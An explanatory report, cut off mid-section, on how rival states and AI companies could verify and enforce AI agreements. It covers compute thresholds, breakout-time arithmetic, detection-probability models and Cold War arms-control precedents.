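# Verifying and enforcing AI agreements between rivals

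## What rivals would promise each other about AI, and what checking means

Rival states and rival companies sometimes promise each other to limit what they do with artificial intelligence (AI). Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party keeps such a promise. Enforcement means acting to prevent, stop or penalise a violation. Both ideas come from arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union worked on them for decades. Applying them to AI is new, and most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China.

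One promise between those two countries dates from 19 November 2026, when US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

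It is hard to tell from these accounts what the two men promised. In the same sentence, Bessent spoke of humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and of AI not acting alone in "major military actions". A drone that selects and destroys one truck with no operator would break a promise about any decision, but might well be allowed under a promise about major actions. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of AI in general remaining under human control. TechRadar, in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, noted that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, and that neither has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

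Four things are easy to run together here: the promise, its verification, a finding of violation, and enforcement. Suppose that in a later crisis a Chinese missile battery fires a salvo, and American analysts suspect that no officer approved it. Whether the salvo falls under the agreement at all depends on the promise, meaning the exact words that say what each side will or will not do. Verification is the work of getting hold of launch logs, intercepted signals or testimony and judging what they show. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, adopts the definition that United Nations bodies use, under which the work runs from collecting information to a judgement on compliance. (Computer scientists use the same word for checking that software behaves as expected, which is a different activity.)

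A finding of violation is the decision to treat that judgement as established and act on it. Governments can share the evidence and still disagree about the finding, and a government with strong evidence may prefer to keep quiet, for instance to protect an informant. Enforcement covers the response, from a protest to sanctions, and anything the parties arranged beforehand to make cheating difficult. The Shenzhen understanding contains a promise but, as far as either government has disclosed, none of the other three. However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

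### How developers train and run a large model

What one rival can check about another's AI depends on how AI is built. A large AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine its output for any input. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in text in small pieces called tokens, has the model predict the next token, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. The developer then usually trains the model further on scored tasks, adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

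All of this is arithmetic, nearly all of it multiplication and addition. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A common rule of thumb for the main phase of training is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens).

Two of the six operations produce the prediction, and four calculate how to correct the weight. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

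Developers do this work on specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand H100s would finish the example run in about 17 days, while a thousand would take nearly six months. Because countries and companies own many kinds of chip, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. The chips sit in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. Ten thousand H100s and their supporting equipment draw somewhat more than ten megawatts. "Compute" means the processing work or the chips that supply it.

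A model's weights are much easier to move than the chips that trained it. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, so someone can copy them onto a portable drive and carry it across a border in a pocket. The chips fill a hall. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues build their proposals around chips for this kind of reason, because compute is physical and states can control it more easily than data or algorithms, the other main inputs. They also expect compute to remain a useful point of control as methods change, since nobody can develop or run AI without hardware.

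A limit in FLOP still has weaknesses. It restricts the product of chips and time, so a party with few chips can reach a forbidden total by running them for longer. Harack and colleagues also deliberately assume that developers may learn to spread one training run over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of compute can produce. If algorithms improve quickly, a threshold that catches every dangerous model when the agreement is signed may miss some two years later.

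### Promises and the traces they leave

An agreement could ask for many things, and they differ a great deal in what an outsider could observe.

| Promise | Trace that compliance or cheating leaves | What the trace can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs | Data centers, power draw, chip inventories, logs of chip use | A run on chips nobody reported; one large run presented as several small ones |
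| Stay below a compute cap | The same, plus a count of the FLOP in each run | A more capable model from better methods at the same FLOP |
| Test models before deployment | Test records, evaluators' reports, the date of release | Whether the tested weights are the ones in use; use inside the company before release |
| Stop certain research | Staff, publications, purchases, some experiments on chips | Work that needs few chips, or only people and paper |
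| Keep humans in military decisions | Command logs, written doctrine, the weapon's software and wiring | Whether the person weighed the decision or only confirmed it |

A promise to declare training runs is hard to check, even though it looks the mildest of these promises because it forbids nothing that a party is willing to report. A party can prove that a listed run took place by opening its records, but to prove that the list is complete, it must show that no other large run happened anywhere in the country. An agreement therefore has to deal with both declared compute (the chips and workloads a party has reported) and undeclared compute (those it should have reported but did not).

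States can check some of a rival's compliance without its help. Satellites and other remote collection, which treaties call "national technical means", can show a new data center and its power supply. They cannot reliably show what the chips inside are calculating, and Harack and colleagues conclude that one-sided methods are of limited use for rules about computation. Checking the rest requires cooperation. In their terms, the state being examined is the "Prover", which tries to demonstrate compliance to a "Verifier". This creates a transparency-security trade-off, because access that shows compliance can also expose information a rival could exploit.

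Harack and colleagues estimate how verifiable several kinds of agreement would be now and after five years of serious effort. They judge that rules on computation in data centers can't be verified today but could be after five years. Over the same period, the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons would rise only from "very limited" to "limited". A system to detect and respond to computational emergencies isn't verifiable now but might become so. Agreements to pool resources for a common goal are already verifiable, because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see where the resources go. The five-year estimate for data centers depends on somebody building and installing the verification equipment, and states have to begin that work well before they need the result.

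How the parties word the promise also matters. A goal such as "AI remains under human control" has to be turned into concrete claims that an inspector can find to be true or false, such as "No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP took place at this site between these dates." Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat this conversion as a task in itself, then discuss three complementary ways to check such claims, through oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

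### Why human control of a weapon is hard to check

The Shenzhen understanding belongs to the last row of the table. In his report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt examined the closely related problem of how an inspector could establish whether AI controls the use of force in a system such as a military drone.

He names complexity, invisibility and secrecy as the obstacles. The code in such machines is long, and machine learning produces algorithms that even skilled engineers cannot read. An algorithm leaves no visible mark while it runs, so a drone controlled by AI can look identical to one controlled by a human. States and companies also guard their algorithms closely and are reluctant even to identify which systems use AI. Together, these obstacles lead to an all-or-nothing view of inspection. Any software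 the inspector has not seen might contain a hidden program able to fire the weapon, and no military is likely to show an adversary all the software.

Mittelsteadt gets around this by inspecting much less. A drone has subsystems such as navigation, communication, targeting and firing. The owner divides them into "quarantine zones", which stay closed and which the inspector assumes contain AI, and "verification zones", which the owner opens. The firing subsystem goes into a verification zone, and the inspector traces where its commands can come from. If any command can come from a quarantine zone, the inspector has to assume that AI could fire the weapon. If every command comes from a verification zone and traces back to a human operator, the drone passes, and the operating system and sensors stay secret. Since the owner could change the software after the visit, the inspector also keeps a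 cryptographic hash of the approved code, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the code.

This is a clever way to simplify the problem, and Mittelsteadt presents it as a starting point that engineers still need to test. It also answers a narrower question than the one Trump and Xi raised. Tracing a firing command to a human operator shows that a person pressed the button, but an officer who approves each machine recommendation within two seconds leaves the same trace as one who thinks it over. In a VOA interview about the understanding, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub worried that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A "major military operation" also involves staffs, plans and many weapons, so an inspector would have no single firing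 circuit to open.

### The reference case: declare and monitor large training runs

A promise about training runs is much easier to verify. From here on, this report uses the version in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) as its reference case. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, meaning those the agreement applies to. A run above this threshold is a violation unless it is both declared and monitored. Daley does not specify the threshold.

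In outline, each country would pass laws requiring its AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive a narrowly specified part of those records and compare it with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something didn't match, the secretariat would ask for managed access, an inspection in which the host may shield secrets unrelated to compliance. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. The design therefore includes verification, a standard for finding violations, and enforcement, as well as the promise itself. Neither government has disclosed any of these three additions for the Shenzhen understanding.

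The arrangement gives each side warning of what the other is building without requiring either to stop. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but thinks it useful because it makes surprises less damaging. He sets three conditions. Both sides must expect development to continue. Neither can believe that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. And if one side suddenly discovers what the other has been doing, the resulting emergency mobilisation must cost more than either could gain by concealment. If a large enough lead in AI brings a decisive and durable advantage, the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring, though the laggard would welcome it.

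That last condition is hard to meet at present. CBS News reported that after the September summit in Washington, Trump put the American lead at a year or more and told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was refusing to share AI with China, which is different from refusing to let training runs be monitored, but the same reasoning could easily apply to both. The reference case therefore assumes a shared interest that the two governments have not shown they have. Daley acknowledges this and also concedes that a two-country agreement is a simplification, since other states host relevant chips and cloud services and a real regime would need their cooperation. The case is useful because it is specific enough that one can ask, for each part, what an inspector would have to see, who would have to reveal it, and whether a discovery would come early enough to matter.

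### Promises between rival companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six competing AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord describes four layers of control for each company: internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment; an internal team that checks whether those controls work; an external auditor or evaluator; and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

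Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, found the accord's safeguards sensible but its commitment empty in the Council's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He had earlier negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin judged the accord's wording by that standard and objected to it (in the part of the article reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire). The companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the controls, a statement nobody can show to be false. The word "will" appears only where they undertake to meet regularly about standards. Martin's more serious complaint is that the accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing new capabilities. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI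 pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes a related criticism, that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Part of the objection to the wording is now somewhat weaker, because members of the administration's AI task force met the signers on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and by the same day the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance. Whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline has a yes or no answer, but the company still largely decides what the auditor may examine and against which standard.

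The accord also gives a company that suspects its rivals of cutting corners no evidence that would change its mind. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. The National Law Review's account of the four layers includes no step at which OpenAI would learn whether Google had kept its word, or the reverse. But the American signers answer to a government that could turn the promise into law and send its own inspectors. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so any checking between them depends on what each is willing to let the other see.

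## When checking is good enough

A government that sees only part of what its rival does must decide whether it sees enough. Because no inspection system can guarantee detection of every violation, the physicist Allan Krass asked in *Verification* (1985) what scale of evasion would matter militarily. Arms controllers have mostly settled on treating verification as adequate if it would detect a significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A violation is significant if it is large enough to change the parties' relative security.

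A company that declares a training run three days late breaks the reference agreement between the United States and China, but it doesn't change the balance between the two countries, as a hidden run that produces a far more capable model might. Edward Ifft makes a similar distinction in a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts. He separates lesser violations, such as those by field commanders who don't know an agreement's details, from violations that defeat the agreement's purpose.

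Critics of this standard thought it excused cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written during the Cold War, rejected the view that Soviet violations were irrelevant because the secret advantages were small, and counted missile-tracking radars among the most serious violations. The best known of these radars, at Krasnoyarsk, stood deep inland, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 forbade it. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation, but people could still disagree about its military significance, since the radar would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

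### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions, but scientists could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In December 1962 he wrote to President Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four.

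The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, denied making one. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, recalled asking for one inspection for every five unidentified events. That meant 12 a year if the Soviet estimate of 60 events was right, and up to 20 if there were 100. He had then said that the United States might come down to between eight and ten. He also gave a practical reason for refusing two or three. The inspecting side could never risk using its last visit, because it would have none left for the rest of the year.

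On 18 February 1963, Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections in instructions to its Geneva delegation (Office of the Historian, *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*). An American delegate later told the disarmament conference there that seven was a move towards the Soviet position and a sign of genuine interest in a ban, according to the ENDC record. Daley concludes that both three and seven reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology.

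Officials did try to calculate. At a White House meeting on the same day, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of suspicious events at about 60 a year and said that six, or eight to ten, inspections gave a high enough probability to rule out a significant test, according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). But Smith, in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, had worked through McNamara's own method and reached an alarming result. To prove a violation, the inspecting side had to

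1. detect the seismic event,
2. select it from all the other events,
3. choose an inspection area that contained the test site, and
4. find evidence of the test once there.

The overall probability is the product of the four steps' probabilities. Picking six events out of 60 at random gives only a 1 in 10 chance at the selection step, and the other steps reduce it further. Smith calculated a 1 in 100 chance of discovering a violation with five inspections and fairly conservative assumptions, and a 3 in 100 chance with six inspections and fairly liberal ones.

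Supporters of the quota could reply that a single test didn't matter. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) reasoned, according to CIA Director John McCone's summary for the meeting, that the United States would detect a series of tests and that anything less would not be meaningful. Simple arithmetic supports the general idea. Suppose that the 60 events include five secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random but always recognise a test when they visit one. Seven inspections would then have a 47 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and three inspections would have a 23 per cent chance. If there was only one test, the chances would be 12 and 5 per cent.

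McCone disagreed because he thought the Soviet Union could spread a series of tests over several locations, escape detection and still learn something useful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also argued that tests too small to detect could produce significant weapons developments. The two sides in Washington would therefore have disagreed about the treaty even if they had agreed on the seismology.

Smith saw that dismissing undetected tests as insignificant also undercut the case for inspections. If such tests could not change the military balance, the United States had no technical need for inspections at all, as the Soviets had been saying. He preferred an uninspected moratorium, with American laboratories ready to resume testing quickly, to a badly inspected treaty that made everyone complacent. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and the treaty the three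 governments signed in August did not cover underground tests.

### Significance and time as numbers

Paul Nitze attended the February meeting as an assistant secretary of defense. Twenty-five years later, defending a treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate, he gave the definition of effective verification that arms controllers still use. If the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit. Under this definition, effective verification requires the ability to respond as well as detect. Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a 1989 American assessment of the strategic arms treaty START likewise distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in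 time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has set numbers for how much material matters and how quickly a diversion should be detected. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out the possibility of a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The timeliness goals for detection are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that would first need further enrichment or a reactor.

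These deadlines are based on how long a cheater would need. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time it takes to turn diverted material into bomb components. The rule assumes that the cheater has already built the necessary facilities, rehearsed the process with dummy components, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. The equivalent assumption for AI would be that the cheater has connected its chips, prepared its data and tested its code on small runs before it breaks the agreement, so detection time would be counted from the start of the forbidden run.

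### How likely detection has to be

A rival that might be caught may decide not to cheat, so inspection can work without catching everyone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) noted that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a quota of inspections that would be a "reasonable deterrent". The probability of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what the cheater stands to win and lose.

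Suppose that a government gains G, compared with complying, if it cheats and nobody detects it in time. If the other side does detect it and responds, the government ends up L worse off than if it had complied. With a detection probability of p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is worth zero on this scale. The government therefore complies when the average is zero or less, which means when

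p ≥ G / (G + L).

A 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a secret test if a government expects to lose as much from exposure as it could gain from the test. If the loss is four times the gain, 20 per cent is enough. Smith's 1 in 100 chance would deter only a government that expected to lose at least 99 times as much as it could gain.

The condition becomes very demanding when a government believes that the prize is decisive. If L stays at 1, the required probability is 90 per cent when G is 9, 99 per cent when G is 99, and 99.9 per cent when G is 999. Raising L to match is difficult because there's a limit to how much sanctions or a renewed race can hurt a great power. A government that expects its new model to give it lasting dominance may also expect the penalty to do little harm, in which case L falls as G rises. The condition depends on what the cheater believes, even if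 mistakenly, and the inspecting side has to guess at that belief.

Detection also has to lead to a response. If a government thinks its rival would act on only 60 per cent of detections, and that it could otherwise keep its full gain from cheating, then p × 0.6 must reach G/(G + L) to deter it. When the gain and loss are equal, this means the rival must detect cheating about 83 per cent of the time. If the rival would respond to only 40 per cent of detections, even perfect detection would not be enough in that case.

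### How long a forbidden run takes

Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation to the result that the agreement was meant to prevent. For a training run, most of it follows from a division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation).

Ten thousand H100-equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table gives times for other sizes at the same utilisation.

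| Size of run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |

The American instructions of February 1963 set a time limit for each step of an inspection. Washington would have had up to 60 days after a suspicious event to submit its seismic data. The Soviet Union would then have had seven days to add information, the Americans seven to decide on a visit, and the Soviets five to arrange it. The inspectors would have had six weeks on site and 30 days to report. These limits add up to 151 days, and officials were considering another three to six months for drilling. In 151 days, 10,000 H100s could finish the 10²⁵ run five times.

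An AI secretariat could work faster, since chip records are digital. But if it received records once a month, a whole run might take place between two reports. Suppose instead that it receives them weekly, allows a week for an explanation and another to arrange and carry out a visit, and that the governments then take two weeks to agree on what happened and act. If a run began just after a report, the response would come on day 35, six days too late. With daily records and a response arranged in advance, the governments might get the total down to two weeks. That would be fast enough for a run on 10,000 chips but far too slow for one on 100,000, and acting in haste would make the governments more likely to respond to a false alarm.

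The table somewhat understates total breakout time, because developers also need time to run experiments, restart failed runs, train the model further on scored tasks and deploy it. Buying and installing 10,000 hidden chips takes months, during which someone may notice. But a violator could instead switch chips it had declared for serving customers to training, which requires no visible construction, so the IAEA's assumption of a well-prepared cheater seems the right one to plan around.

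### Compute growth during a pause

One forbidden run may not put a country ahead. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a rival would need to overtake a country that keeps its word, and how that time changes while an agreement lasts. In his agreement, which is stricter than the reference case, both countries stop research that makes AI more capable but continue research that makes it safer.

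The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader's advances, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, 10.6 per cent in Gan's example, and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less and less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month lag.

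Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so at a given level of capability it doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same while both comply, but a secret programme that starts later starts with more chips. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year of full compliance and 5.74 months after two.

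Gan then adds a game in which each country chooses whether to cheat. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, a successful breakout 3.2, and waiting while the other side breaks out 0.6. A cheater caught in time falls back to the race. In the terms used above, G is 0.7 and L is 1.5, so the detection probability has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32 per cent takes m = 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

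Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. This limits m to about 0.056 findings per month, which is enough to deter cheating only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. In this example, the catch-up time drops below that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would lose more from the monitoring than they gain from pausing.

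The end date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. A one-month delay in restarting the leader's programme brings the end forward to month 14.8. If compute doubles every three months, the end comes at month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in only 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

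Gan says he chose the national values for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The more robust result is that the catch-up time shrinks during a pause that both sides honour, as long as their compute keeps growing. Some of the other assumptions favour the agreement. The game assumes that every finding is true and public, and its cost of monitoring leaves out the secrets that monitoring exposes. The game also counts being overtaken as a defeat, which works against the agreement, although in Gan's simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the highest level of capability first.

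A 32 per cent chance of detection also leaves a determined cheater with a 68 per cent chance of success. That may be enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but few governments would find it reassuring. To hold the chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for. More detection would also be needed if the prize were decisive. If a successful breakout were worth 16 instead of 3.2, the required detection probability would be 90 per cent and the window would have to be 41 months long.

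If one side cheats in this game, the victim punishes it by racing again, which harms the victim too. When Gan replaces his mild risks with those of the scenario behind the model, where an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather let the follower win than race again. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

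### Better algorithms

Gan's two countries stop improving their training methods while they pause. The reference agreement forbids no research, so under it they would keep improving them. The FLOP needed for a given capability falls whenever somebody finds a more efficient way to train, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model threefold each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP when the parties sign would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. Ten thousand H100s could train it in just over three days, and a thousand could do it in a month. If the treaty still set its threshold at 10²⁵, the run would not violate it. If the party training the model had also acquired more chips, the two effects would multiply.

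The parties could agree to lower the threshold every year. But each reduction would extend the rules to more ordinary runs, which the secretariat would have to examine, and to smaller clusters, which are easier to hide. The parties could also shorten the deadline for detection as the agreement ages, as Gan suggests, or set an earlier end date for the restrictions. In any case, they would have to regularly revise how much compute counts as a significant quantity, and share enough about their own progress to agree on the new figure.

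### Certain detection, too late

An inspection regime that finds every undeclared run may still find one only after the model is finished. Suppose the secretariat reconciles the records of every chip in both countries every 90 days. If one country begins a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s the day after a reconciliation, it will have the finished model on day 30, but the secretariat won't discover the run until day 90.

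Detection is certain here, but it comes too late to guarantee compliance. The condition p ≥ G/(G + L) doesn't apply, because it assumes a response in time to take the benefit away. A cheater who keeps the benefit and is penalized afterwards will comply only if the penalty alone is at least as large as G. Tax authorities manage with late detection because they can recover the money with interest. Model weights fit on a portable drive, so no inspector could be confident of having recovered every copy, and there may be no penalty large enough if the cheater thinks the model is decisive.

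Gan gives a similar example for a longer pause. An agreement that requires detection within a year looks reasonable at the start, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But if the follower begins cheating after a year of compliance, it needs only 8.61 months to catch up. Inspectors who discover the cheating in the tenth month have met the treaty's standard, but the follower is already ahead.

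Whether day 90 is too late depends on what the agreement was meant to prevent. If the model is dangerous as soon as it exists, for example because it can immediately carry out devastating cyberattacks, the regime fails. The reference case has the more modest aim of reducing surprise. If the cheater needs a year to turn its model into a military or economic advantage, discovery on day 90 leaves about ten months to respond, and the regime might well be adequate.

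Smith's preference for readiness over poor inspection also applies here. A country with chips, data and code standing by could respond to the discovery of a violation with a matching run and have a comparable model 29 days later. This would remove much of the cheater's gain without any punishment. Unfortunately, the same readiness would let that country commit a violation within a month, so its rival has to plan for both possibilities.

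## How much intrusion rivals will accept

Suppose China wants to know what an American data center is computing. It could send inspectors the United States has agreed to admit. It could photograph the building from a satellite, which the United States hasn't agreed to but does nothing to stop. Its hackers could also break into the building's computers and shut them down.

In consented access, such as inspection, the host lets the other side in and can set conditions. In tolerated observation, such as satellite photography, the host has not agreed to be watched, or has agreed only not to obstruct it, and its systems keep working as before. Interference, such as shutting down a rival's computers, alters or disables the host's systems. Rivals have accepted a good deal of observation and occasionally some access. They do not accept interference, but an outsider who has broken into a computer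 to watch can often interfere as well.

### Why states turn inspectors away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't fully explain why rivals so rarely limit their weapons, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it.

1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals would both be better off with the same political settlement and fewer weapons.
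2. A state that promises not to arm may still be tempted to do so secretly. It will comply only if the other side is likely enough to notice.
3. The state can raise that likelihood by granting more access, so the fear of secret cheating has a remedy.
4. The same access may reveal things that would help the other side in a war or an arms race.
5. If the access needed to show compliance reveals too much, no agreement is possible.

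This is the transparency-security trade-off. In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, state A monitors and state B may arm. (In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and get the same main results.) In each round B can spend k on arming, which succeeds with probability a. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability t. S is the surplus that peace creates and that A can use to reward B for complying. N is what B gains from being newly armed, compared with being caught and punished, and d is a discount factor slightly below 1. With other letters than the paper's, B will not cheat secretly if

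d × [a + t(1 − a)] × S ≥ d × a × N − k.

The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating. The bracket is the probability that A finds out, either because B succeeds and reveals its new strength or because A detects a failed attempt. The right side is what B expects to gain. With the invented values a = 0.1, N = 10, S = 2 and k = 0.2, and ignoring the discount, A needs a one in three chance of detecting a failed attempt. If B could arm twice as fast (a = 0.2), A would need an 88 per cent chance.

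Sometimes A's own satellites and spies are good enough, and the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise B has to open up, and a further condition applies:

1 + dW − k + d[aX + (1 − a)Y] ≤ 1/(1 − d).

W is what A could get by attacking or racing while B is open to inspection. X is what B could get from a conflict once it has new weapons, and Y is what B could expect if it shut the inspectors out but failed to arm. The right side is the value of everything in dispute, counted as 1 per round, over all future rounds. The left side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal. If the left side is larger than the right, no division of the benefits can keep both states in the deal.

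Greater openness raises t, which makes the first condition easier to meet, but it also raises W, which makes the second harder to meet. An open deal is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both conditions.

If openness reveals nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible, even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, A would see a violation at once and respond exactly as it would have without an agreement, so A loses nothing by signing. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a decisive prize requires almost certain detection, because B could provide that certainty if openness were safe.

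Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that each round is so short that B can achieve little before A reacts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, so a round of inspection and response would have to be shorter than that. They also assume that everyone learns immediately when B succeeds, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. But a government with a powerful new model might prefer to use it secretly. In that case, the first a in the bracket disappears, and the required chance of detection in the example above rises from 33 to 44 per cent.

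### Battleships and missile factories

Between the world wars, the great powers signed naval treaties in Washington and London that limited large warships but had no provision for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so counting planes from outside was not enough. Britain refused inspections that would have shown how few supplies it had, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

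The Cold War is a better test because the United States and the Soviet Union first failed and then managed to reach an agreement on the same weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles with inspections anytime, anywhere. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes.

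The two sides signed a treaty in 1987 after narrowing the inspections. The Americans proposed continuous access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. This arrangement could have missed some cheating, but both sides thought it would catch enough.

Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the cases are important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. A government's fear of exposure is also hard to measure separately from its general reluctance to sign. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. If they were right, the trade-off was less severe than it had looked, and domestic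 politics explains more than Coe and Vaynman allow.

### How inspectors in Iraq became a threat

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the International Atomic Energy Agency deal with Iraq's nuclear programme. An international body seems a good way to avoid the trade-off, because its inspectors can see everything and tell member governments only whether the country is complying. This depends on the inspectors keeping everything else to themselves.

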